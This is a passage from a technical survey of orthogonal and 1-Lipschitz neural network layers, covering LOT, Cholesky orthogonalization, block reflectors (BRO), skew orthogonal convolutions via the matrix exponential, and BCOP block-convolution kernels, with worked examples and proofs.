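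W stays the same when V is doubled. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage over exponential layers, which move closer to the identity as their weights get smaller. Common practices such as small initial weights and weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, would therefore bias those layers towards the identity. The Cayley transform depends on scale in the same way.

To find the inverse square root, LOT uses Newton's iteration on two matrices at once. Write G = VᵀV, start with Y₀ = G and Z₀ = I, and repeat

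Yₖ₊₁ = ½ Yₖ(3I − ZₖYₖ),
Zₖ₊₁ = ½ (3I − ZₖYₖ)Zₖ.

The sequence Z converges to the inverse square root G^(−1/2), and Y converges to the ordinary square root G^(1/2). The case where G is the number 0.25 makes this easy to check, since its square root is 0.5 and its inverse square root is 2:

| Step | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.344 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 1.738 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 1.951 |
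| 4 | 0.500 | 1.998 |

The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau and colleagues (2023), wrongly says that Y converges to the inverse square root. Lai and colleagues define Y, then write that "this iteration" converges to the inverse square root, which could lead readers to make the same mistake. Code that used Y would compute V(VᵀV)^(1/2), whose singular values are the squares of V's. After the scaling described next, these are at most 1, so the layer would still be 1-Lipschitz and a test of its norm might not reveal the error. But the layer would shrink most signals, which an orthogonal layer is meant to avoid.

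The iteration converges if ‖I − G‖ < 1, which means that all eigenvalues of G lie strictly between 0 and 2. Xu and colleagues divide each frequency's matrix V by the square root of the Frobenius norm of VV*, so no eigenvalue of G exceeds 1. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of a matrix's entries. The division does not affect the final W, which does not depend on the scale of V. An eigenvalue of exactly 0 is still a problem for a square V, because a singular matrix has no inverse square root.

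We can follow the convergence one singular value at a time. In each step, a singular value s of the current estimate ZₖV becomes

s(3 − s²)/2.

If s starts between 0 and 1, it rises towards 1 and never passes it. Stopping early therefore leaves the layer's norm slightly below 1, apart from rounding errors. Xu and colleagues observed this in their trained layers, which use ten steps. Convergence is very fast near 1, and they prove that the error ‖I − ZₖYₖ‖ after each step is at most the square of the error before it.

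The iteration is slow when s is near zero, because each step multiplies s by at most 1.5. Ten steps multiply it by at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a singular value that starts at 0.001 ends below 0.06. This is consistent with Lai and colleagues' report that LOT did not produce an orthogonal layer when they started it from Kaiming initialization, a standard scheme for random initial weights. They attribute the failure to numerical instability on badly conditioned matrices, whose largest and smallest singular values differ greatly, and saw it even in 64-bit arithmetic.

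Xu and colleagues also start from V = I wherever the channel counts match, but for a different reason. They found the training loss changed very unevenly with V, which made deep networks hard to train. For the same reason, they add a residual connection that averages a layer's input and output, x/2 + f(x)/2. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, this raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by 1.4 percentage points. The average is still 1-Lipschitz, but it is generally not orthogonal. If f rotates its input by 90 degrees, for example, the average shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. Their networks therefore lost part of the gradient norm preservation that the convolutions provide.

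### Cholesky orthogonalization

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, orthogonalize with the Cholesky decomposition. It writes a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, meaning that all entries above its diagonal are zero. For an invertible V, they decompose VVᵀ = LLᵀ and solve LW = V for W. Then

WWᵀ = L⁻¹ · VVᵀ · (Lᵀ)⁻¹ = L⁻¹ · LLᵀ · (Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I.

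Because L is triangular, solving for W requires only substitution, one row at a time. This gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, which scales the first row to length 1, then subtracts from each later row its components along the rows already processed and scales the remainder to length 1.

Take V = [[3, 4], [1, 2]]. Its first row has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second row, (1, 2), has a component of 2.2 along it. Subtracting that component leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has length 0.4, and scaling gives (−0.8, 0.6). So

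W = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]].

LOT turns the same V into approximately [[0.86, 0.51], [−0.51, 0.86]]. Cholesky orthogonalization keeps the direction of the first row and makes each later row orthogonal to the ones before it, whereas LOT adjusts all rows together to stay as close to V as possible. Both results are orthogonal, but they respond differently to a change in the weights.

Hu and colleagues say their method is more numerically stable than ordinary Gram–Schmidt and typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. They orthogonalize I + V instead of V, so that zero weights give the identity, which they say makes training more effective when many such layers are stacked.

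They use it only for dense layers, and Brau and colleagues' table of constructions leaves its entry for convolutions blank. The algebra would allow a convolutional version. The complex Cholesky decomposition exists for any invertible matrix P at a given frequency, and conjugating P conjugates the result, so the output would be real. But Trockman and Kolter's proof would not apply, because Gram–Schmidt depends on the order of the rows and so does not commute with a change of basis. Orthogonalizing the blocks would therefore give a different convolution from orthogonalizing the full matrix, but it would still be real and orthogonal.

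### BRO and block reflectors

The block reflector orthogonal layer, or BRO, uses a matrix V with m rows and r columns, where r is less than m and the columns are linearly independent. Its formula is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects any vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting this projection once would remove that part of the vector, but W subtracts it twice, which reverses that part and makes W a reflection.

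For V = (1, 1), written as a column, VᵀV is 2 and

W = I − [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]],

which sends (x, y) to (−y, −x). The vector (1, 1) comes out as (−1, −1), so it has eigenvalue −1. The perpendicular vector (1, −1) comes out unchanged, so it has eigenvalue 1.

The general proof is just as short. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so Π² = Π, and Π is symmetric. Hence W is symmetric too, and

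WᵀW = (I − 2Π)² = I − 4Π + 4Π = I.

W multiplies every vector in the span of V's columns by −1 and leaves every vector perpendicular to that span unchanged. It therefore has r eigenvalues equal to −1 and m − r equal to 1. If V were square and invertible, its columns would span the whole space, and W would be −I whatever the weights were, so training could not change the layer.

This is why Lai and colleagues choose r smaller than m. They use m/8 in one family of networks, and m/8, m/4 or m/2 in BRONet, the architecture they designed for this layer. A smaller r requires less computation, but the layer then reflects fewer directions.

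For a convolution, V is a kernel with m × r channels, and the layer applies the formula at each frequency with V* in place of Vᵀ. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, the layer builds a square matrix of the larger size and keeps only the rows or columns it needs. Lai and colleagues' proof that the result is real has a small gap because they treat V as square, and the formula always gives −I for square V. Pairing conjugate frequencies shows that the result is real for rectangular V too.

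BRO needs no iteration because its only difficult operation is inverting the r×r matrix VᵀV, which elimination does in a fixed number of steps. Lai and colleagues present this as an advantage over LOT, which uses Newton steps, and over exponential layers, which cut off an infinite series. The Cayley transform also needs only an inverse, so BRO has no such advantage over it. Trockman and Kolter found that their Cayley layers, in 32-bit arithmetic, changed the norm of random inputs by less than one part in 100,000.

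BRO also requires VᵀV to be invertible, so the columns of V must be linearly independent at every frequency. The Cayley transform has no such condition because I + A is always invertible. With r = 1, for example, if every channel of V has the kernel [1/2, 1/2], then V is zero at the frequency of an alternating signal, and the BRO formula divides zero by zero. Random weights are unlikely to make the columns exactly dependent, but rounding errors grow as the columns get close to dependent.

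### Which orthogonal matrices each map can reach

Three 2×2 matrices are enough to distinguish most of the maps: a rotation by 90 degrees, a swap of the two channels, and a rotation by 180 degrees (−I).

| Map | 90° rotation | Swap | 180° rotation | All matrices it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | yes | no | no | orthogonal, without eigenvalue −1 |
| LOT | yes | yes | yes | every orthogonal matrix |
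| Cholesky | yes | yes | yes | every orthogonal matrix |
| BRO, r = 1 | no | yes | no | orthogonal and symmetric, with exactly one eigenvalue −1 |

LOT and Cholesky orthogonalization can produce every orthogonal matrix because they leave an orthogonal V unchanged. Every BRO matrix has the eigenvalue −1, so a BRO layer always reverses some direction and cannot come close to the identity. No Cayley matrix has this eigenvalue, so Cayley and BRO have no matrices in common.

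BRO's set also has a lower dimension. For m = 64, specifying a general orthogonal matrix takes 2,016 independent numbers, but specifying a BRO matrix takes r(m − r), which is 1,024 for r = 32 and 448 for r = 8. The Cayley transform uses all 2,016 and misses only a negligible fraction of the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1.

Multiplying reflections partly makes up for this. Applying the BRO matrix for (1, 1) and then the one for (1, 0) gives a rotation by 90 degrees, which neither can produce alone. In a network, though, activations usually separate the layers, so the layers' combined effect is not just the product of their matrices.

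A map that can produce every orthogonal matrix may still not reach all of them in training. The determinant of a real orthogonal matrix is 1 or −1, and LOT and Cholesky orthogonalization give W a determinant with the same sign as V's. To change that sign gradually, V has to pass through a matrix with determinant zero, where neither formula works. A LOT layer that starts at the identity is therefore likely to keep a determinant of 1 at frequencies where its matrix is real, such as the zero frequency. At the other frequencies V is complex, so its determinant can go from positive to negative without passing through zero.

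The size of the trainable kernel restricts a convolutional layer much more than the choice of map does. All n² matrices come from the same k×k kernel, so they cannot vary independently. With 64 channels on a 32×32 image, specifying an orthogonal circular convolution takes about 2.1 million numbers, but a 3×3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. Each layer can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible convolutions.

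LOT can reproduce any orthogonal convolution that already has a k×k kernel by using that kernel as V. It can therefore shift an image by one pixel. A Cayley layer cannot do this on an image of even width, because the shift then has an eigenvalue of −1, which the Cayley transform cannot produce. A BRO layer cannot either, because its matrix is symmetric and would have to move pixels equally in both directions.

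The differences between these methods may not matter much for trained networks. Hu and colleagues know of no theory that favors one of them in general, and chose among them by experiment. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal layer, yet their networks of BRO layers performed about as well as networks built from LOT or exponential layers. Apparently, a stack of restricted layers with activations between them is expressive enough.

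## Skew-symmetric kernels and the matrix exponential

The matrix exponential, like the Cayley transform, turns skew-symmetric matrices into orthogonal ones. It suits convolutions because a network can apply it by repeating an ordinary convolution a few times and adding up the results, without a Fourier transform or matrix inverse. *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows* (Hoogeboom et al., 2020) introduced this operation for normalizing flows, which are generative models made of invertible layers. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) applied it to skew-symmetric kernels, which makes the layer, called a skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), orthogonal as well as invertible.

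### Why the exponential is orthogonal

The exponential of a square matrix A is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

which converges for every A. Transposing each term gives exp(A)ᵀ = exp(Aᵀ), and for a skew-symmetric A this is exp(−A). Now multiply the series for exp(−A) by the series for exp(A) and collect equal powers. By the binomial theorem, the coefficient of Aⁿ is (1 − 1)ⁿ/n!, which is zero for every n above 0. Only the identity remains, so exp(A)ᵀexp(A) = I.

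In two dimensions, take A = [[0, a], [−a, 0]]. Its square is −a²I, so the even powers in the series add up to cos(a) · I and the odd powers to sin(a) · A/a. The result is

exp(A) = [[cos a, sin a], [−sin a, cos a]],

a rotation by the angle a. Unlike the Cayley transform, the exponential can produce a rotation by 180 degrees, at a = π.

In any dimension, the exponentials of skew-symmetric matrices are exactly the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1. The determinant is always 1 because the determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries, which are all zero when A is skew-symmetric. The exponential therefore cannot produce a swap of two channels, which has determinant −1. Where a network needs to permute channels, Hoogeboom and colleagues suggest adding a 1×1 convolution made of reflections, which takes little compute.

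### Making a kernel skew-symmetric

The matrix J of a convolution is too large to store, so SOC has to make it skew-symmetric by changing only the kernel. This requires knowing which kernel has the matrix Jᵀ. For one channel and a 3×3 kernel, the answer is the same kernel rotated by 180 degrees:

[[a, b, c], [d, e, f], [g, h, i]] becomes [[i, h, g], [f, e, d], [c, b, a]].

We can see why by following the weight f, which multiplies the pixel to the right of the current one. In J, f is in the row of each pixel and the column of its right-hand neighbor. Transposing J swaps rows and columns, which puts f in the row of the neighbor and the column of the original pixel. The output at each pixel now includes f times the pixel on its left, so f has moved to the left side of the kernel. The other weights also move to their opposite positions, except e, which stays in the center.

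With several channels, transposing also swaps the roles of input and output channels. Write M′ for the kernel M after both changes. SOC trains an unconstrained kernel M and uses

L = M − M′.

For one channel, L is

[[a−i, b−h, c−g], [d−f, 0, f−d], [g−c, h−b, i−a]],

which has only four independent weights. With 64 channels, L has 18,400 independent weights, about half of the 36,864 in M.

Singla and Feizi prove that every skew-symmetric kernel L of odd width has the form M − M′. If L′ = −L, then M = L/2 gives M − M′ = L/2 + L/2 = L. The width must be odd for the kernel to have a center, so they pad even-width kernels with zeros. They also extend the construction to complex kernels and three-dimensional convolutions.

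### Applying the series, with or without wrapping

The layer never computes exp(J) as a matrix. Given an image x, it computes

x + L⋆x + L⋆(L⋆x)/2! + L⋆(L⋆(L⋆x))/3! + …,

where ⋆ denotes convolution. Each term comes from the previous one by one more convolution and one division, so twelve terms take eleven convolutions. Using −L in place of L inverts the layer. For a skew-symmetric kernel the inverse is also the transpose, so the same series with −L carries gradients backwards.

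When the input and output channel counts differ, SOC builds a skew-symmetric kernel with the larger number of channels. It then adds zero-filled input channels or discards the surplus output channels. It handles strides with invertible downsampling.

The proof of orthogonality requires only that J is skew-symmetric. The argument about the weight f also holds with zero padding, because a weight that falls outside the image appears in neither J nor Jᵀ. SOC is therefore orthogonal with zero padding, except for the error from truncating the series. Achour and colleagues' theorem about zero padding does not contradict this, because it covers only convolutions with one fixed kernel.

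A signal of three pixels shows the difference. With zero padding, the kernel [−a, 0, a] has the matrix

J = [[0, a, 0], [−a, 0, a], [0, −a, 0]].

For a = π/(2√2), or about 1.11, the exponential is

exp(J) = [[1/2, 1/√2, 1/2], [−1/√2, 0, 1/√2], [1/2, −1/√2, 1/2]].

Its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, so it is orthogonal. But its diagonal is 1/2, 0, 1/2, while a convolution with one fixed kernel has the same value all along the diagonal.

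Singla and Feizi state that they assume zero padding, and the matrices in their SOC proof have no wrap-around entries, so the proof agrees with their code, which also uses zero padding. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* states instead that SOC's proofs assume circular padding while its code uses zero padding. Boissin and colleagues repeat this claim in their description of Orthogonium and add that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

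### How many terms are enough

A network has to stop the series somewhere. Let Sₖ(J) be the sum of the first k terms, from I up to Jᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!. Singla and Feizi prove that for a skew-symmetric J,

‖exp(J) − Sₖ(J)‖ ≤ ‖J‖ᵏ / k!.

A skew-symmetric matrix has perpendicular complex eigenvectors and purely imaginary eigenvalues iθ, with |θ| at most ‖J‖, so it is enough to bound the error for a single number. Let Eₖ(θ) be e^(iθ) minus the first k terms of its power series. Then |Eₖ(θ)| ≤ |θ|ᵏ/k! by induction on k. The bound holds for k = 0 because |E₀(θ)| = |e^(iθ)| = 1. Since Eₖ₊₁ has derivative i · Eₖ and is zero at θ = 0, integrating the bound for k gives |Eₖ₊₁(θ)| ≤ |θ|ᵏ⁺¹/(k+1)!.

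The bound does not hold for all matrices. For the 1×1 matrix 1.8, six terms leave an error of 0.063, which exceeds the bound of 0.047.

| Norm of J | Bound with 6 terms | Bound with 12 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.8 | 0.047 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.1 | 0.12 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| π | 1.3 | 0.0019 |

SOC uses six terms during training, for speed, and twelve during evaluation, so the evaluated network differs slightly from the trained one. At a norm of 1.8, the extra terms can change a layer's output by almost 5% of its length.

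Most of that difference is in direction. For an eigenvalue iθ, the six-term sum multiplies lengths by the square root of

1 + θ⁶/360 − θ⁸/960 + θ¹⁰/14400.

For θ up to 2.1, this factor never exceeds 1.005, so a six-term layer stretches a vector by at most 0.5%, far less than the general bound of 12%. A five-term layer never stretches a vector at these norms, but it shrinks one by about 32% at θ = 2.1. A certificate has to allow for any stretching, which compounds from layer to layer. With twelve terms, the stretching is negligible.

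### Keeping the norm small

The bound is useful only if the norm of J stays small, so SOC rescales the kernel before applying the series. It flattens the kernel into a matrix in four ways, grouping the kernel's height and width each with either the input or the output channels. Singla and Feizi had shown earlier that, for a kernel of height h and width w, ‖J‖ is at most √(hw) times the smallest of the four matrix norms. Dividing the kernel by that smallest norm therefore limits ‖J‖ to 3 for a 3×3 kernel. They then multiply the kernel by 0.7, which lowers the limit to 2.1 and made training converge faster without hurting performance. The largest ‖J‖ they measured in their trained networks was below 1.8.

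In SOC, this limit only determines how many terms the series needs, because exp(J) is orthogonal whatever the norm of J. A loose estimate adds some computation or removes some flexibility, but it does not weaken the certificate. The limit would be useless as a Lipschitz bound for the network, since 2.1⁴⁰ is about 7.7 trillion.

The rescaling also limits which maps the layer can produce. The norm of J is the largest angle, in radians, by which exp(J) rotates any plane, so no SOC layer with a 3×3 kernel rotates a plane by more than 2.1 radians, or about 120 degrees. On images at least three pixels wide, ‖J‖ also has a lower limit, the norm of the kernel flattened with one row per output channel, which is at least 0.7 after rescaling. Every such layer therefore rotates some plane by at least 40 degrees and cannot be the identity. The rescaling cancels the overall size of the weights, so Xu and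 colleagues' objection that small weights push exponential layers towards the identity does not apply to SOC as published.

### Which convolutions SOC can represent

Without the rescaling, ‖J‖ could be arbitrarily large and the series would need many terms. Singla and Feizi prove that for every real skew-symmetric matrix A, there is a real skew-symmetric B with exp(B) = exp(A) and ‖B‖ ≤ π, so large norms are unnecessary for skew-symmetric matrices in general.

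In the proof, a suitable rotation of the axes splits A into 2×2 blocks [[0, λ], [−λ, 0]], plus a zero if the dimension is odd. The exponential turns each block into a rotation by λ. Adding or subtracting multiples of 2π brings every λ into the range from −π to π without changing the rotations. Sixteen terms of the exponential series for the adjusted matrix would then be enough for an error below 5 × 10⁻⁶, however large A was.

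The difficulty is that B may not be the matrix of a small convolution. Consider the kernel [−2, 0, 2] on a ring of eight pixels. At frequency u its eigenvalue is 4i · sin(2πu/8), so the angles are

0, 2.83, 4, 2.83, 0, −2.83, −4, −2.83.

Only 4 and −4 lie outside the allowed range, and shifting each by 2π gives −2.28 and 2.28. Transforming back to pixels gives a kernel with weights of ±0.43 at distance 1 and ±1.57 at distance 3. The norm falls from 4 to 2.83, but the kernel widens from three pixels to seven. With circular padding, we can make the change separately at each frequency, so the result is still a convolution, but with zero padding it may not be.

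Using the theorem in training would require an efficient way to describe exactly those matrices B that have norm at most π and the same exponential as some small skew-symmetric kernel. Singla and Feizi left this problem open. In 2025, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* still listed as open the related, broader problem of finding a complete parameterization of orthogonal convolutions with a chosen kernel size.

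SOC layers do not include all orthogonal convolutions. With one channel and circular padding, J maps a constant signal to zero, and does the same to an alternating signal if the signal length is even. The exponential therefore leaves both signals unchanged. A one-pixel shift is an orthogonal convolution, but it reverses the sign of the alternating signal, so no one-channel SOC layer can represent the shift.

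### Computing the exponential kernel once

SOC repeats its convolutions for every image, so it is slower to evaluate than BCOP, an earlier layer that builds a single orthogonal kernel from small blocks. During training, it must also store the intermediate image from every repetition to compute gradients. Singla and Feizi nevertheless found that SOC trained faster than BCOP and was more accurate in deep networks.

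Exponentiating fewer connections at once can reduce the computation. *Group and Shuffle* (Gorbunov, Yudin and colleagues, 2024) splits the channels into groups, applies a separate convolution exponential to each group, shuffles the channels between groups and repeats. Every step is orthogonal, so the whole layer is too. With 64 channels in eight groups of eight, two rounds can connect every input channel to every output channel. Applying the convolution once in each round involves 1,024 channel pairs in total, compared with 4,096 for one application of an ungrouped kernel.

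*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* instead computes the exponential of the kernel itself. Block convolution, which merges two successive convolutions into one kernel, can replace each repeated convolution in the series:

I + L + (L ⊛ L)/2! + (L ⊛ L ⊛ L)/3! + …,

where ⊛ denotes block convolution and I is the kernel that copies its input. The layer then applies one convolution per image and stores one intermediate image. Boissin and colleagues implement this in Orthogonium as Adaptive-SOC. It computes the kernel once per weight update, so the cost of that step does not depend on the number of images in a batch.

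The saving in time is smaller than it sounds. Both works attribute this to convolution software, which is optimized for small kernels and large images. Counting multiplications suggests a further reason, because the merged kernel grows with every power of L:

| Terms of the series | Repeated 3×3 convolutions | Merged kernel | Multiplications per pixel and channel pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 11×11 | 45 repeated, 121 merged |
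| 12 | 11 | 23×23 | 99 repeated, 529 merged |

Applying the merged kernel directly thus takes about three to five times as many multiplications. The kernel can also be larger than the image, since images in Singla and Feizi's networks shrink from 16×16 pixels to a single pixel. The main practical gain is lower memory use, which allows larger networks and batches.

Adaptive-SOC also replaces the four flattened matrices with the rescaling from AOL, a norm-bounded layer, to keep the norm of J at or below 1. Boissin and colleagues report that three or four iterations are then enough, instead of the original six. This is consistent with the truncation bound, which is 1/24, or 0.042, for four terms at norm 1, slightly less than for six terms at norm 1.8. However, the norm limit also means that the layer can rotate a plane by at most one radian, or 57 degrees.

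Merging the kernels also changes the output near the image borders. In the three-pixel example, J² has the diagonal −a², −2a², −a², because zero padding cuts off part of the signal after each convolution. The merged kernel for two convolutions is [a², 0, −2a², 0, a²], which puts −2a² everywhere on the diagonal, so the two agree in the middle of an image but not near its edges. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* assumes circular padding in all its proofs, and under that assumption the merged layer is exactly equivalent to the repeated one. With zero padding, the merged layer has a single fixed kernel, so Achour and colleagues' theorem applies and the layer cannot be orthogonal unless that kernel is 1×1. Apart from the error from truncating the exponential series, its norm still cannot exceed 1, because the same kernel is orthogonal on a larger image with circular padding. A certificate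 that relies on this bound therefore stays valid.

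## Building orthogonal kernels from small blocks

Li and colleagues introduced block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) in 2019. It builds an orthogonal kernel of exactly the size the user chooses by merging pieces only two pixels long. A network can then apply the kernel like any ordinary convolution, without a Fourier transform or a truncated series.

### Block convolution and symmetric projectors

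In one dimension, a kernel with n input and n output channels is a list of n×n matrices [A₁, …, A_K]. A₁ multiplies the channel values at the current pixel, A₂ those at the next pixel, and so on. The block convolution B ⊛ A, which applies A and then B as one kernel, has at position t the matrix

(B ⊛ A)ₜ = Σ Bᵢ Aⱼ, summed over all i and j with i + j = t + 1.

This is the rule for multiplying polynomials, with matrices as the coefficients. Multiplying kernels of lengths p and q gives a kernel of length p + q − 1. As with any matrix product, we can group the factors as we like but generally cannot reorder them.

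The building blocks use symmetric projectors, which are matrices P with P = Pᵀ = P². Such a matrix keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest, while I − P keeps what P removes. The rank r of P is the dimension of the subspace. Any n×r matrix R with orthonormal columns gives a projector P = RRᵀ, since RᵀR = I implies (RRᵀ)² = RRᵀ.

The kernel [P, I − P] adds the P part of each pixel to the other part of the next pixel. Its transpose has the two matrices in reverse order, [I − P, P], and merging the two gives

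[P, I − P] ⊛ [I − P, P] = [P(I − P), P² + (I − P)², (I − P)P] = [0, I, 0].

The outer terms vanish because P² = P, and the middle term is P + (I − P) = I. The result is the kernel that copies its input, so [P, I − P] is orthogonal.

For an example with two channels, let P = ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]], which replaces both channels with their average. I − P then gives each channel's difference from that average. Take a ring of three pixels with values (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1):

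| Pixel | Average part of this pixel | Difference part of the next pixel | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

The squares of the inputs add up to 16, and so do the squares of the outputs, because the layer only moves the difference parts by one pixel, and those parts are perpendicular to the average parts they join.

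### The factorization theorem in one dimension

These blocks are enough to build everything in one dimension. Kautsky and Turcajová proved in 1994, in work on wavelets that Li and colleagues build on, that every orthogonal kernel of length K with n input and n output channels has the form

H ⊛ [P₁, I − P₁] ⊛ … ⊛ [P_K₋₁, I − P_K₋₁],

where H is an orthogonal n×n matrix and the P's are symmetric projectors.

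We can prove this by removing one block at a time. Let [A₁, …, A_K] be orthogonal on a long signal. If we shift the kernel by K − 1 pixels against itself, only its first and last matrices overlap, so orthogonality requires A₁A_Kᵀ = 0, which means the rows of A₁ are perpendicular to the rows of A_K. Let P be the projector onto the row space of A₁. Then A₁(I − P) = 0 and A_K P = 0.

Merging the kernel with [I − P, P], which undoes [P, I − P], gives K + 1 matrices. The first, A₁(I − P), and the last, A_K P, are both zero, so K − 1 matrices remain. They form a shorter orthogonal kernel B, and the original kernel is B ⊛ [P, I − P]. After K − 1 such steps, only the orthogonal matrix H remains.

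Signal processing has its own form of this theorem, in which a kernel is written as the matrix polynomial A(z) = A₁ + A₂z + … + A_K zᴷ⁻¹, where z is a complex number of magnitude 1 that stands for a frequency. The polynomial is called paraunitary if A(z) is unitary at every such z. Each block becomes P + (I − P)z, and block convolution becomes ordinary multiplication. By the theorem, every paraunitary polynomial is a product of these factors and one orthogonal matrix. Engineers use paraunitary matrices to design filter banks, which split a signal into frequency bands and can reassemble it without loss.

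Su and colleagues proved that a convolution is orthogonal on signals of every length exactly when its polynomial is paraunitary. A ring of n pixels has only n frequencies at which to check orthogonality, so the kernel [2/3, 2/3, −1/3] is orthogonal on a ring of three pixels without being paraunitary. For a kernel of length K, the two conditions are equivalent on rings of at least 2K − 1 pixels.

### The BCOP algorithm

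To initialize very deep networks, Xiao and colleagues extended the construction to images in 2018 by alternating vertical and horizontal blocks. Li and colleagues turned this into a layer that stays orthogonal throughout training. For a K×K kernel with c input channels and m output channels, where c is at least m, the algorithm is as follows:

1. Orthogonalize a trainable m×c matrix to get H, and treat it as a 1×1 kernel.
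2. Orthogonalize two trainable matrices R and S, each with c rows and c/2 columns (rounded down), and set P = RRᵀ and Q = SSᵀ.
3. Merge the kernel so far with a vertical block made of P and I − P, then with a horizontal block made of Q and I − Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new matrices until there have been K − 1 rounds.

Each round makes the kernel one pixel taller and one pixel wider. After one round it is

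[[HPQ, HP(I − Q)], [H(I − P)Q, H(I − P)(I − Q)]].

Any differentiable orthogonalization method works for steps 1 and 2. Li and colleagues used Björck iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Unlike in the frequency-domain layers, the amount of computation needed to build the kernel does not depend on image size.

With 64 input and output channels, a 3×3 BCOP kernel has 12,288 trainable parameters, compared with 36,864 for an unconstrained kernel. Many of the BCOP parameters are redundant, because rotating the columns of R among themselves leaves RRᵀ unchanged. H has 2,016 degrees of freedom and each of the four projectors has 32 × 32 = 1,024, so the kernel has at most 6,112.

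Training those degrees of freedom improves certified robust accuracy. When Li and colleagues froze the convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the dense layers, the certified robust accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network at radius 36/255 fell from 58.3% to 27.5%.

### A search space in separate pieces

Gradient descent changes a kernel in small steps, so it can only reach kernels that a continuous path of orthogonal kernels connects to its starting point. In one dimension, Li and colleagues proved that the orthogonal kernels of length K with n channels fall into

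2(K − 1)n + 2

separate connected components. For 64 channels and kernel size 3, this is 258.

Counting shifts gives the number of components. A block whose projector has rank r leaves r directions in place and moves the other n − r by one pixel. Adding n − r over all K − 1 blocks gives the kernel's total shift, which can be any whole number from 0 to (K − 1)n. The determinant of A(z) is ±1 times z raised to this total. Because the total is a whole number, it stays constant as the kernel changes continuously, so kernels with different totals lie in different components. The total has (K − 1)n + 1 possible values, and the two possible signs of the determinant of H double the count.

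It remains to show that only the total matters and not how the blocks share it. Merging two blocks gives

[P₁P₂, P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁P₂, (I − P₁)(I − P₂)],

which depends only on the sum P₁ + P₂ and the product P₁P₂. Suppose a unit vector x lies in the subspace of P₂ and is perpendicular to that of P₁. Replacing P₁ with P₁ + xxᵀ and P₂ with P₂ − xxᵀ changes neither the sum nor the product. This moves one unit of rank between the blocks without changing the kernel. Li and colleagues use such moves to even out the ranks, after which all kernels with the same total and the same sign lie in one connected set.

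With a single channel, the formula gives 2K components, which are the K possible shifts with two signs each. This agrees with the theorem that a one-channel orthogonal kernel can only shift its input.

Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal 2×2 kernels on images form at least 2(n + 1)² components, or 8,450 for 64 channels. The four matrices of any such kernel add up to an orthogonal matrix. If each of the four is multiplied by the inverse of that sum, the top two add up to one projector and the left two to another. Each projector can have any rank from 0 to n, which gives (n + 1)² pairs of ranks. The determinant of the orthogonal matrix can be 1 or −1, which again doubles the count.

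BCOP deals with this by fixing the rank of every projector at half the number of channels. Projectors of that rank form a connected set, and it has the highest dimension of any rank. The layer can then no longer produce kernels built from projectors of other ranks, but Li and colleagues showed that doubling the number of channels recovers them. Given an n×n projector P of rank k, one can build a 2n×2n block-diagonal matrix with P in the upper left corner and a diagonal matrix of n − k ones and k zeros in the lower right. This matrix is a projector of rank n for any k, and it treats the original n channels exactly as P does. The n extra channels carry zeros.

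One channel is enough to see how this joins the pieces. On its own, the channel can stay in place or move by one pixel, with nothing in between. Add a spare channel and let P project onto the direction (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0 the original channel stays in place, and at θ = 90° it moves by one pixel. Every angle in between also gives an orthogonal kernel. At 45°, the projector is the averaging matrix from the example above, and the layer turns a signal x into two channels,

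½(x(i) + x(i+1)) and ½(x(i) − x(i+1)).

The path from "stay" to "move" thus passes through a blur, with the spare channel holding the detail that the blur removes.

Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters. The published proof also has a small gap. It extends H with an identity matrix, which preserves the sign of H's determinant and so leaves two components. Reversing the sign of one spare channel where necessary fixes this. More seriously, the theorem covers only kernels made of alternating vertical and horizontal blocks, and some orthogonal kernels on images cannot be built this way.

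### Which two-dimensional kernels are missing

The one-dimensional proof does not extend to images. We can treat a two-dimensional kernel as a one-dimensional vertical kernel whose matrices depend on the horizontal frequency. At each frequency, the rows of the top matrix are still perpendicular to those of the bottom matrix. But the spaces these rows span can change with the frequency, while a block uses the same projector P at every frequency.

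Li and colleagues found a 2×2 orthogonal kernel with two channels that BCOP cannot produce:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½[[1, 0], [−1, 0]] | ½[[1, 0], [1, 0]] |
| Bottom | ½[[0, −1], [0, 1]] | ½[[0, 1], [0, 1]] |

In a 2×2 BCOP kernel, the top matrices are HPQ and HP(I − Q). Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives zero, because Q(I − Q) = 0. For the kernel in the table, the same product is ¼[[1, 1], [−1, −1]]. Orthogonality requires only that this product and the corresponding one for the bottom row sum to zero, and here they do.

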